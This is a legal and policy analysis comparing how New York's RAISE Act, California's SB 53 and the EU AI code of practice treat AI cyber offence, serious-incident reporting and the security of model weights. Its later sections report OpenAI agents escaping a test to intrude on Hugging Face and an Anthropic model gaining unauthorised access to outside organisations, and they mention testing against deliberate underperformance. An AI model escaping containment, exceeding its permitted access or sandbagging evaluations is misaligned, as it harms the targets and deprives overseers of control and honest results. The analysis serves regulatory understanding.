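The March print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained an earlier, looser rule, which required only that the developer's activities make it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* called New York's standard narrower than California's, citing the "probable consequence" test.

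That comparison fits weapons best, because a person will usually release the pathogen or poison. For hacking, the bill already required the model to have acted without meaningful human intervention, so the clause would have applied less often. It could still have mattered when both a person and a model played a part, for example if a thief stole a model's weights, told the model to rob banks and left it to work alone. The developer could argue that the thief inflicted the harm, and the dispute would then be about whether the theft was foreseeable and whether better security would have stopped it.

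The amended act has no such clause. It keeps a provision from the June bill that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The provision does not specify when a court should accept that argument.

### How California's wording replaced New York's

Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025. In an attached memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the changes she required were "chapter amendments", which a New York governor and legislature agree on before the governor signs a bill, and which lawmakers pass afterwards.

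Lawmakers introduced the amendments the day before the 2026 session opened. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced most of the act's text with California's but kept several RAISE provisions. The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 on January 28, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and the Assembly followed on March 11.

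The quoted part of the memorandum does not mention the crime clause, but the complaint would apply to it, since a developer would have had to consider every Penal Law crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. However, lawmakers also adopted California's size test and its definition of a reportable incident, so they may simply have adopted the cyber wording along with those provisions.

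The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the entire earlier article. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. It therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
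|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Number of incidents | No limit stated | No limit stated | A single incident |
| Conduct that covers a hack | Any Penal Law crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | A cyberattack, or murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Human involvement | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
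| Model aids someone else's crime | Covered, if the model acts with limited human intervention | Covered, if the model acts with no meaningful human intervention | Not mentioned for cyberattacks |

The lower casualty figure makes the amended definition easier to meet, but the other changes mostly make it harder. If a person watches a model carry out a hack and does nothing, they have arguably not intervened, so the June bill could have covered the attack. Under the amended act, the developer could argue that watching counts as oversight.

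The amendments reduced coverage of cyber incidents most in the reporting rule. The June bill required a report when a model autonomously did something that no user had requested, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It did not require any injury or minimum loss. If a model stole $200 million from a bank on its own initiative, the theft would probably have been reportable under the June bill, but it usually would not be under the amended act, as in California.

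### Do the two states' final texts differ?

New York's current clause, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), matches the clause in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) word for word. Both cover a cyberattack and then list "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense". The exclusions also match. New York writes out "fifty" where California uses the numeral. Neither state defines "cyberattack".

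The drafters took the list from California without adapting it to New York's criminal code, which calls theft "larceny" and treats extortion as one form of it. A court would probably read "theft" as larceny. The list also leaves out the computer offences in Article 156, so those no longer decide whether a hack counts, though a court could still use them to interpret "cyberattack".

New York's opening findings leave out California's reference to malicious uses and AI-enabled hacking, so a lawyer in New York cannot cite that language to support a broad reading of the cyber clause.

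Summaries can make the California and New York clauses look less alike than they are. The Future of Privacy Forum shortened California's list of crimes to "criminal conduct". Readers could wrongly conclude that fraud or arson would count, and that California's clause is broader than New York's, which names four crimes.

### Many summaries describe the old law

Anyone looking up the RAISE Act is likely to find the 2025 text. Some pages were accurate when their authors wrote them and have since gone out of date, while others contain mistakes:

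- The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a policy database, shows the old critical harm definition.
- Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes duties for "large developers" and the old definition of a frontier model.
- A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* also summarises the 2025 text, but warns readers that changes were coming.
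- JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists an audit duty that is not in the law, and gives the effective date as July 1, 2027.
- Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), from July 2025, quotes "limited human intervention", which lawmakers had already replaced.
- IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* presents the casualty threshold, the weapons and the autonomous conduct as separate alternatives. In the bill, a hack had to meet the conduct test and also cause the deaths, injuries or damage.

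The name of the harm is the quickest way to tell which version of the RAISE Act a page describes. A page that mentions "critical harm", 100 casualties or a $10 million fine describes the superseded version. The current law refers to "catastrophic risk", more than 50 casualties and a first fine of up to $1 million.

### Is it better to name the act or to use a crime analogy?

New York's first approach had three advantages. Article 156 defines the elements of its offences, so a lawyer could check whether a model had entered a system without permission and altered data there. Authorised security testing would not normally have counted, because it is not a crime. New computer offences could also have counted without an amendment to the RAISE Act.

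Criminal law mainly assigns blame after the event, but a frontier developer has to assess risk in advance. Its engineers can test whether a model can break into a network and delete files, but they can't easily test whether an imagined person doing the same thing would have had reasonable grounds to believe it was allowed. Whether the person had such grounds also makes no difference to the victims' losses.

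The RAISE Act names the conduct, a cyberattack, and so avoids the question of a model's state of mind, at least on the face of the text. Security teams already use the word "cyberattack". It could cover a flood of traffic that alters no data, which is one of the harder cases under Article 156. However, the term leaves the same uncertainty about borderline cases as in California.

Naming the conduct is the better choice for a law about risk assessment, but New York gave up more precision than it needed to. Lawmakers could have defined a cyberattack by its outward features, such as unauthorised access, destruction of data or disruption of a service, without including a mental element. Article 156 already contains much of the language for such a definition.

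### What is different in practice?

A developer that has prepared for SB 53 will find most of the New York duties familiar. One small difference is that New York requires the frontier AI framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A brief paragraph on autonomous cyberattacks might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

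New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The cost of a cyberattack often takes weeks to establish, but under this standard a developer with credible early estimates above $1 billion could not safely wait for a final figure.

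MultiState notes that the final act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did. An employee worried about a model's hacking ability would therefore have to rely on other laws for protection.

New York also relies on a financial regulator, while California uses an emergency agency. The new office in the Department of Financial Services is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to EconoTimes. The department already enforces cybersecurity rules for financial companies, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out, so it has experience with computer intrusions. In September 2026, a top New York regulator told the state's banks and insurers that the launch of powerful AI models could be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

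DIGIT is just starting. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the hire in September and Hochul's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act does not currently require one.

New York's DIGIT office may adopt whatever rules are needed to implement the act, a broad power that SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services. DIGIT may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use its rulemaking power to explain what "cyberattack" means, which California leaves to developers and courts. It could not lower the $1 billion threshold or remove the autonomy condition, because both are in the statute.

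The office's power to require reports of smaller AI-run intrusions is less certain. The act's examples of extra requirements include follow-up information after a critical safety incident, and developers could argue that such requirements apply only to incidents the act already covers. But the examples are explicitly not a complete list, so the office has a reasonable case for asking about attacks below the threshold.

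## How does the EU code of practice define cyber offence?

The EU code of practice defines cyber offence as the risk that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The definition contains no casualty figure or sum of money. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to assess this risk for its most advanced models, and to withhold a model if the risk is unacceptable.

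### Where cyber risk appears in the AI Act

The binding articles of the AI Act do not list cyberattacks by AI models as a separate kind of harm. They rely on the broader term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, breaks the Act's definition into three elements:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
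- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes companies that build products on the model.

The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If hackers cut off a city's power, the harm could fit several of these categories.

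Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers that international work on AI has identified, and refers to finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and using them in operations. It lists interference with critical infrastructure separately, as a possible effect of models that use tools or control physical systems. A recital is introductory text that explains a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

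Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, among other duties, but it does not explain how to test a model's hacking ability or how much ability is too much. The code provides that detail. CSET called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

### A voluntary code backed by binding duties

Developers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, while any other developer must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

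Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta notably did not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Otherwise, developers of models with unremarkable hacking skills would also have to complete the full cyber assessment.

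### The final text

Cyber offence is one of four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The cyber definition has two sentences. The first describes the danger as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", with critical infrastructure as an example. The second gives two ways in which a model can create that danger:

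- "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors": a person with little training might be able to run an attack that once needed an experienced team.
- "Significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations": a skilled group might attack a thousand companies in the time it used to need for ten.

The text then gives four examples of how this could happen: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Operational use means using the model in a live attack, and attack scaling means repeating an attack across many targets.

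Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. A signatory must therefore consider both routes and may have to consider others. Critical infrastructure is also only an example, so an attack on a retail chain can count.

The glossary does not define "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "cyber-attack". Read strictly, the first sentence requires an attack to be both large and sophisticated, which might exclude a crude phishing campaign against 50 million people or a sophisticated intrusion into one ministry. When the meaning is in doubt, signatories have to interpret the list in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. That approach favours including the phishing campaign if the likely harm is severe. The ministry intrusion is a harder case because the harm may not spread beyond the ministry.

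It is also unclear whether a model "enables" an attack that it starts on its own. The reference to malicious actors suggests a human attacker. But signatories must also assess the risk of loss of control, which covers models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down, so a developer could not ignore autonomous hacking by arguing that it belongs under the other heading.

### What changed during drafting

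The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Cyber offence was on the list from the start, but the surrounding text changed considerably.

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. The final text still mentions the other two. The ability to automate AI research is now listed as a possible source of other risks, and discrimination is among the subjects that signatories consider when they look for further risks.

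The first draft described cyber offence briefly, in terms close to recital 110, and gave vulnerability discovery and exploitation as examples. The final definition is longer and in one respect narrower, because a model's ability to find software flaws must now be linked to large, sophisticated attacks. It refers to barriers, impact and scale to explain what that link might look like.

DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes separate parts of the first draft on systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, which the final code combines in one chapter. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The chairs also replaced key performance indicators, which are set measures of whether a company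 is meeting its commitments, with stronger reporting commitments. Dropping the indicators is consistent with a cyber definition that contains no figures.

The best-known dispute over the list was about discrimination and other fundamental rights risks, not cyber offence. Civil society groups objected when the third draft made it optional to consider those risks. Some still worry that cyber risk will draw attention away from fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources "solely" on cyber offence and loss of control.

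Industry objected mostly to the rules' overall burden. Bertuzzi reports that companies complained the Act diverts money from engineers to lawyers, although OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission on the codes. In their statement, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not discuss the cyber wording.

### Following one model through the process

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that the code's risk process applies to each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. It would apply, for example, if a signatory wanted to sell access in Europe to a model that can turn most newly published software flaws into working exploits within an hour.

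When identifying systemic risks, the developer must always include cyber offence, so it does not have to decide whether cyber offence meets the three elements of systemic risk. The developer must also look for risks that the code does not specify, such as risks to economic security.

The developer writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. For example, a criminal gang with few skills could use the model to attack hospitals before they can install a software update, or a government hacking team that already writes good exploits could use it to work much faster. The code lets the developer choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail.

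**The developer gathers evidence and tests the model.** It studies past incidents, forecasts and the abilities of competing models. Its tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks could miss an unexpected skill. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and should draw out at least as much ability as the attackers in the scenarios could. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

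Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found none. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what these evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is also exempt. A new model would not qualify for this exemption if it scored higher on hacking tests than the older model and the improvement materially increased the risk.

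The developer estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros.

**Set risk tiers.** For cyber offence, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The code does not supply the tiers, but the developer might choose these:

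| Tier | What the model can do | Planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes simple exploits for well-known flaws | Refuses clearly malicious requests; the developer monitors use |
| 2 | Turns most newly published flaws into reliable exploits | Only vetted security teams can use it for exploit work |
| 3 | Finds unknown flaws and combines them into a full intrusion | No release until new safeguards pass outside testing |

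The imagined model is in tier 2. The developer must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond that tier. This gives the AI Office some warning before a more dangerous model exists.

The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by applying its criteria with a safety margin, to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and improvements to the model after release. It may go ahead only if both the cyber risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If either is not, it must take steps such as delaying the release, restricting access or withdrawing a model already released. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

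To reduce the risk, the developer needs safeguards that withstand people who try to defeat them. It could filter the model's output, train the model to refuse exploit requests, and release it first to a small group of vetted users. It must separately protect the model's weights from theft.

**Report to the AI Office.** The developer normally gives the AI Office a report by the time of release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic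 risk.

After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators access to it. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. It would need to revise the report sooner if criminals found a reliable way around the model's refusals.

In this process, the developer writes the scenarios, chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable. But it must justify those choices to a regulator that can ask for evidence, and publishing a policy and following it is not enough to meet the code's requirements.

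### When a cyberattack becomes a serious incident

The duty to report a serious incident comes from Article 55, and the code sets the deadlines for signatories:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
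| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, not from the attack. If investigators trace a March attack to the model in June, the developer reports in June. It must also report if it has good reason to suspect a link. Indirect involvement also counts, so the rule can cover an attack in which a gang used malware the model wrote months earlier.

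The first report describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analysing the cause is due within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

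The Act's own definition of a serious incident is narrower on hacking than the code's. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that has not signed the code might argue that data theft is not a serious incident if nothing was damaged. The AI Office would then have to argue that the theft harmed property or breached privacy rights.

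The word "irreversible" could also be hard to apply. If ransomware shuts down a hospital network for four days and engineers then restore it, the disruption has ended, even though some patients missed treatment that cannot be replaced. A signatory would probably still have to report the attack within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this.

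### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission was already dealing with cyber-capable models before its enforcement powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, model access once the powers took effect in August.

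In July, the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said that advanced models can create exploits in minutes or hours at a fraction of the cost of human experts (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She compared this with the grey market, where a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million. At the end of that month, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

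When enforcement began on August 2, the European Commission named cyber offence among the risks that developers must address and announced a secure channel for whistleblowers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can test models, fine developers and restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* followed on August 10, with detailed rules on how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how it runs cases that may end in a fine.

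The first requests for information went to leading developers in late August and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Other subjects were external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

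Two incidents in the summer made these subjects urgent. One was the Hugging Face intrusion, which began when OpenAI agents escaped a test. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Herbosch, OpenAI told the AI Office about its incident and disclosed it publicly. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

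The Commission asked in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Its scientific panel had held a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet ruled on whether either incident involved a failure to manage cyber offence risk.

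The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that it does. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

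The code partly supports the Commission's position, because signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act beyond its legal limits. The exemption is also easier to invoke for some models than for others. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI's argument would be stronger for the unreleased one.

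Staffing may limit what the AI Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan. The code's chairs had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, and a report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. In a later letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

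### What difference does the missing figure make?

The EU code's test is whether a model significantly increases the danger of large, sophisticated attacks, while California and New York set fixed thresholds for casualties and damage.

| | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | "Large-scale", with no figure |
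| Number of incidents | A single incident | No limit stated |
| Help for a human attacker | Not mentioned for cyberattacks | Included |
| If the developer finds the risk too high | It must follow its own framework; the law does not ban release | It may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Assessment results | Public summaries | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |

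The difference is clearest in incident reporting. If a model stole $200 million from a bank, the theft would usually go unreported in California and New York. Under the EU code, it would be a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have to report it within five days. The developer would not need to wait for a final estimate of the losses.

The European approach also suits risk assessment better. Engineers can measure whether a model writes working exploits, but they can only guess whether someone will use one to cause $900 million or $1.1 billion in damage. The European approach can also cover a spying campaign that steals secrets from hundreds of companies, even if nobody can put a price on the secrets.

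The code's definition gives companies less certainty than a threshold of $1 billion in confirmed losses, because they cannot be sure when a barrier has fallen "significantly". The question becomes whether the risk is acceptable rather than how large the loss is, and the developer is the first to decide. One signatory might accept a 1% chance of €500 million in damage, while another might refuse to release a model with the same risk. The code's cyber definition does not settle which of them is right, so the AI Office will have to decide case by case.

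## Is a model's power to attack the same issue as its own security?

A model's power to attack and its own security are separate issues, although SB 53 and the EU code regulate both, and people often call both "cybersecurity". Cyber offence is about harm that a model does, or helps someone do, to other people's computer systems, such as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write ransomware. Model security is about protecting the developer's own systems, especially the model's weights. If a spy copies a chatbot's weights from the company's servers, that is a problem of model security even if the model is no good at hacking.

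| | Attacks by a model, or with its help | Attacks on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: main provision | A cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight can be a catastrophic risk | The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights |
| SB 53: harm needed | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | None for the framework duty; a death or injury before the company must report a theft |
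| EU code: main provision | Assess cyber offence and keep the risk acceptable | Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection |
| EU code: effect of publishing the weights | The duty to manage the risk continues | The security duty ends |

### Weight security in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. The developer must describe these practices even if it believes its model could never cause a catastrophe.

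California's SB 53 does not set a security standard, so a company that promises little security in its framework has few security obligations under the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts this with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which required developers to have cybersecurity protections. New York has since replaced most of that text with California's.

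The wording also leaves some doubt about what the company must describe:

- "Unreleased" has no definition. Customers can use a commercial model over the internet while its weights stay on the company's servers. Those weights should probably count as unreleased, because otherwise the duty would lapse for most commercial models on launch day.
- "Modification or transfer" does not clearly include access. An intruder with a stolen password might run an unreleased model for weeks without copying or changing it.

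The public may learn little from this part of a framework, because a developer can redact whatever it needs to protect its own cybersecurity. The developer must explain the redaction where it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

### The EU security commitment

The AI Act's binding articles address model security more directly than cyber offence. CSET (2025) lists the cyber and physical security of models as one of four obligations in Article 55, whereas cyber offence is covered only as a type of systemic risk.

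The European Commission's code sets out detailed measures for meeting the security obligation. A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the company expects, which for a leading developer would probably mean foreign intelligence services.

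The code then lists protective measures, including keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and hiring people to try to break in. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. The developer must still manage the published model's cyber offence risk, even though it can no longer monitor or cut off most users.

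### How summaries blur the two

Some summaries use a phrase that could mean either duty, or describe one duty as if it were the whole law. Few plainly mistake one duty for the other.

The most important ambiguous phrase is in a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* lists "model-enabled CBRN threats, major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It is unclear whether "model-enabled" also describes the cyber-attacks. A reader could conclude that a developer must report any major hack of its own network, which SB 53 does not require. Free Malaysia Today's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* (2025) repeated almost the same wording for a general audience.

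Readers can also easily make the opposite mistake and take critical safety incidents for ordinary security breaches at the developer. MultiState (2025) said that a company must report a critical safety incident if it "occurs internally at the company", which fits a break-in at the developer but not a released model that attacks a bank. California may reinforce this mistake by having developers submit their reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which also offers public bodies help with defending their networks.

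Other writers concentrate on the developer's security:

- Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* covers passwords, access management and background checks at length, but never mentions cyber offence. Its details are mostly right, but a corporate security manager could finish the article without learning that the code requires hacking tests.
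- Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, introduces Illinois's new frontier AI law as one that makes developers "adopt cybersecurity safeguards" for weights. The Illinois General Assembly's text lists weight security as one of ten framework subjects, in the same words as California's. Nee also gives January 2027 as the start date, but the framework duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
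- Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, files the Illinois law under "Cybersecurity regulation".

The clearest mix-up is in a press article, The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*, which lists "security audits" among SB 53's requirements and mentions criticism of xAI for not releasing its "security tests". SB 53 does not require security audits, and the tests it deals with assess what a model might do. The Decoder is a German outlet, and its wording may come from the German word *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security.

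EU bodies use "cybersecurity" even more broadly. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the financial system, called frontier models "highly capable in the cybersecurity domain" because they can carry out automated attacks. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word for both testing AI models and defending hospitals, banks and power companies. This usage is normal, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, but a promise to "improve AI cybersecurity" could refer to limiting a model's power to attack, securing the model itself, or neither.

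Some summaries treat the security of model weights as a separate duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it apart from risk assessment and mitigation, and Davis Wright Tremaine's outline of SB 53 gives it its own entry.

### Why a good result on one says little about the other

Different people usually do the two jobs, and they look for different things:

| | Cyber offence | Model security |
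|---|---|---|
| Who usually does the work | Teams that test models and build safeguards | The company's information security team |
| Typical test | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws when its safeguards are off | Whether hired attackers can reach the weights |
| Useful evidence | Test scores, studies of how much the model helps novices, records of misuse | Access logs, the register of copies, outside security reviews |
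| Response to a bad result | Stronger refusals, restricted access, a delayed release | Software fixes, fewer people with access, better isolation of the weights |

A company could keep its weights in a heavily guarded data centre and still sell public access to a model that writes working exploits for anyone who asks. Criminals would not need to steal it. Another company could train its model to refuse such requests and ban customers who persist, but leave a copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

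A single "security" score can mislead. A scored analysis published by Stanford Law School (2025) gave an earlier draft of SB 53 a 4 for security. The reasons it gave all concerned protecting the developer, such as safeguards for weights and the treatment of unauthorised access as an incident, so the score does not measure how well the bill dealt with models that hack other people.

Securing AI models is also becoming a compliance field of its own. One RAND study examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, looking for lessons for AI developers and the US government. Those sectors have long experience of guarding dangerous materials and private records, but much less of measuring whether a product can carry out a cyberattack.

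In California, the maximum penalty is the same for both duties, but a security case could be much easier to prove. If a company promises in its framework to encrypt its weights, investigators can check whether it did. If the company left a type of cyberattack out of its risk assessment, the state may have to show that the risk was foreseeable and material, and that the attack met every part of the harm definition.

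Under the EU code, a serious weakness in either area can stop a release. The remedy depends on the area, because better encryption will not make a public model less likely to write malware.

### When someone steals the weights

A security failure becomes a cyber offence problem when someone steals a model's weights, because the thief could then use the model for attacks. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the EU code cites as guidance, warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

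Many of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A thief who copies the model's weights and runs them on other computers avoids all of these. The model may still refuse some requests, because the developer trained it to, but the thief can train it further until it stops. Restricting a strong hacking model to vetted security teams therefore works only as long as nobody steals the weights.

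The European Commission's code lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of systemic risk, and signatories must consider their models' current and expected capabilities when they set the Security Goal. A company whose new model does much better on hacking tests should therefore check whether its defences are still strong enough.

SB 53 connects the two issues by recognizing that a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "storage" of a model, as well as from its development, use or deployment. Careless storage could therefore count as a source of catastrophic risk if thieves took a model and let it attack companies unsupervised. Theft alone is not enough, because the model must also do something the statute lists.

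California's separate rule on reporting weight theft produces some odd results. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to attack a hospital with ransomware, directs every step, and one patient is injured:

| How the gang got the model | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|
| It paid for an ordinary account | Probably not: people directed the attack, and the casualties are far below the threshold |
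| It stole the weights | Possibly: the theft arguably resulted in bodily injury, and this rule has no autonomy condition and needs only one injury |
| It stole the weights, but the attack caused $3 billion in damage and no injuries | Probably not: the theft rule does not count financial loss, and people directed the attack |

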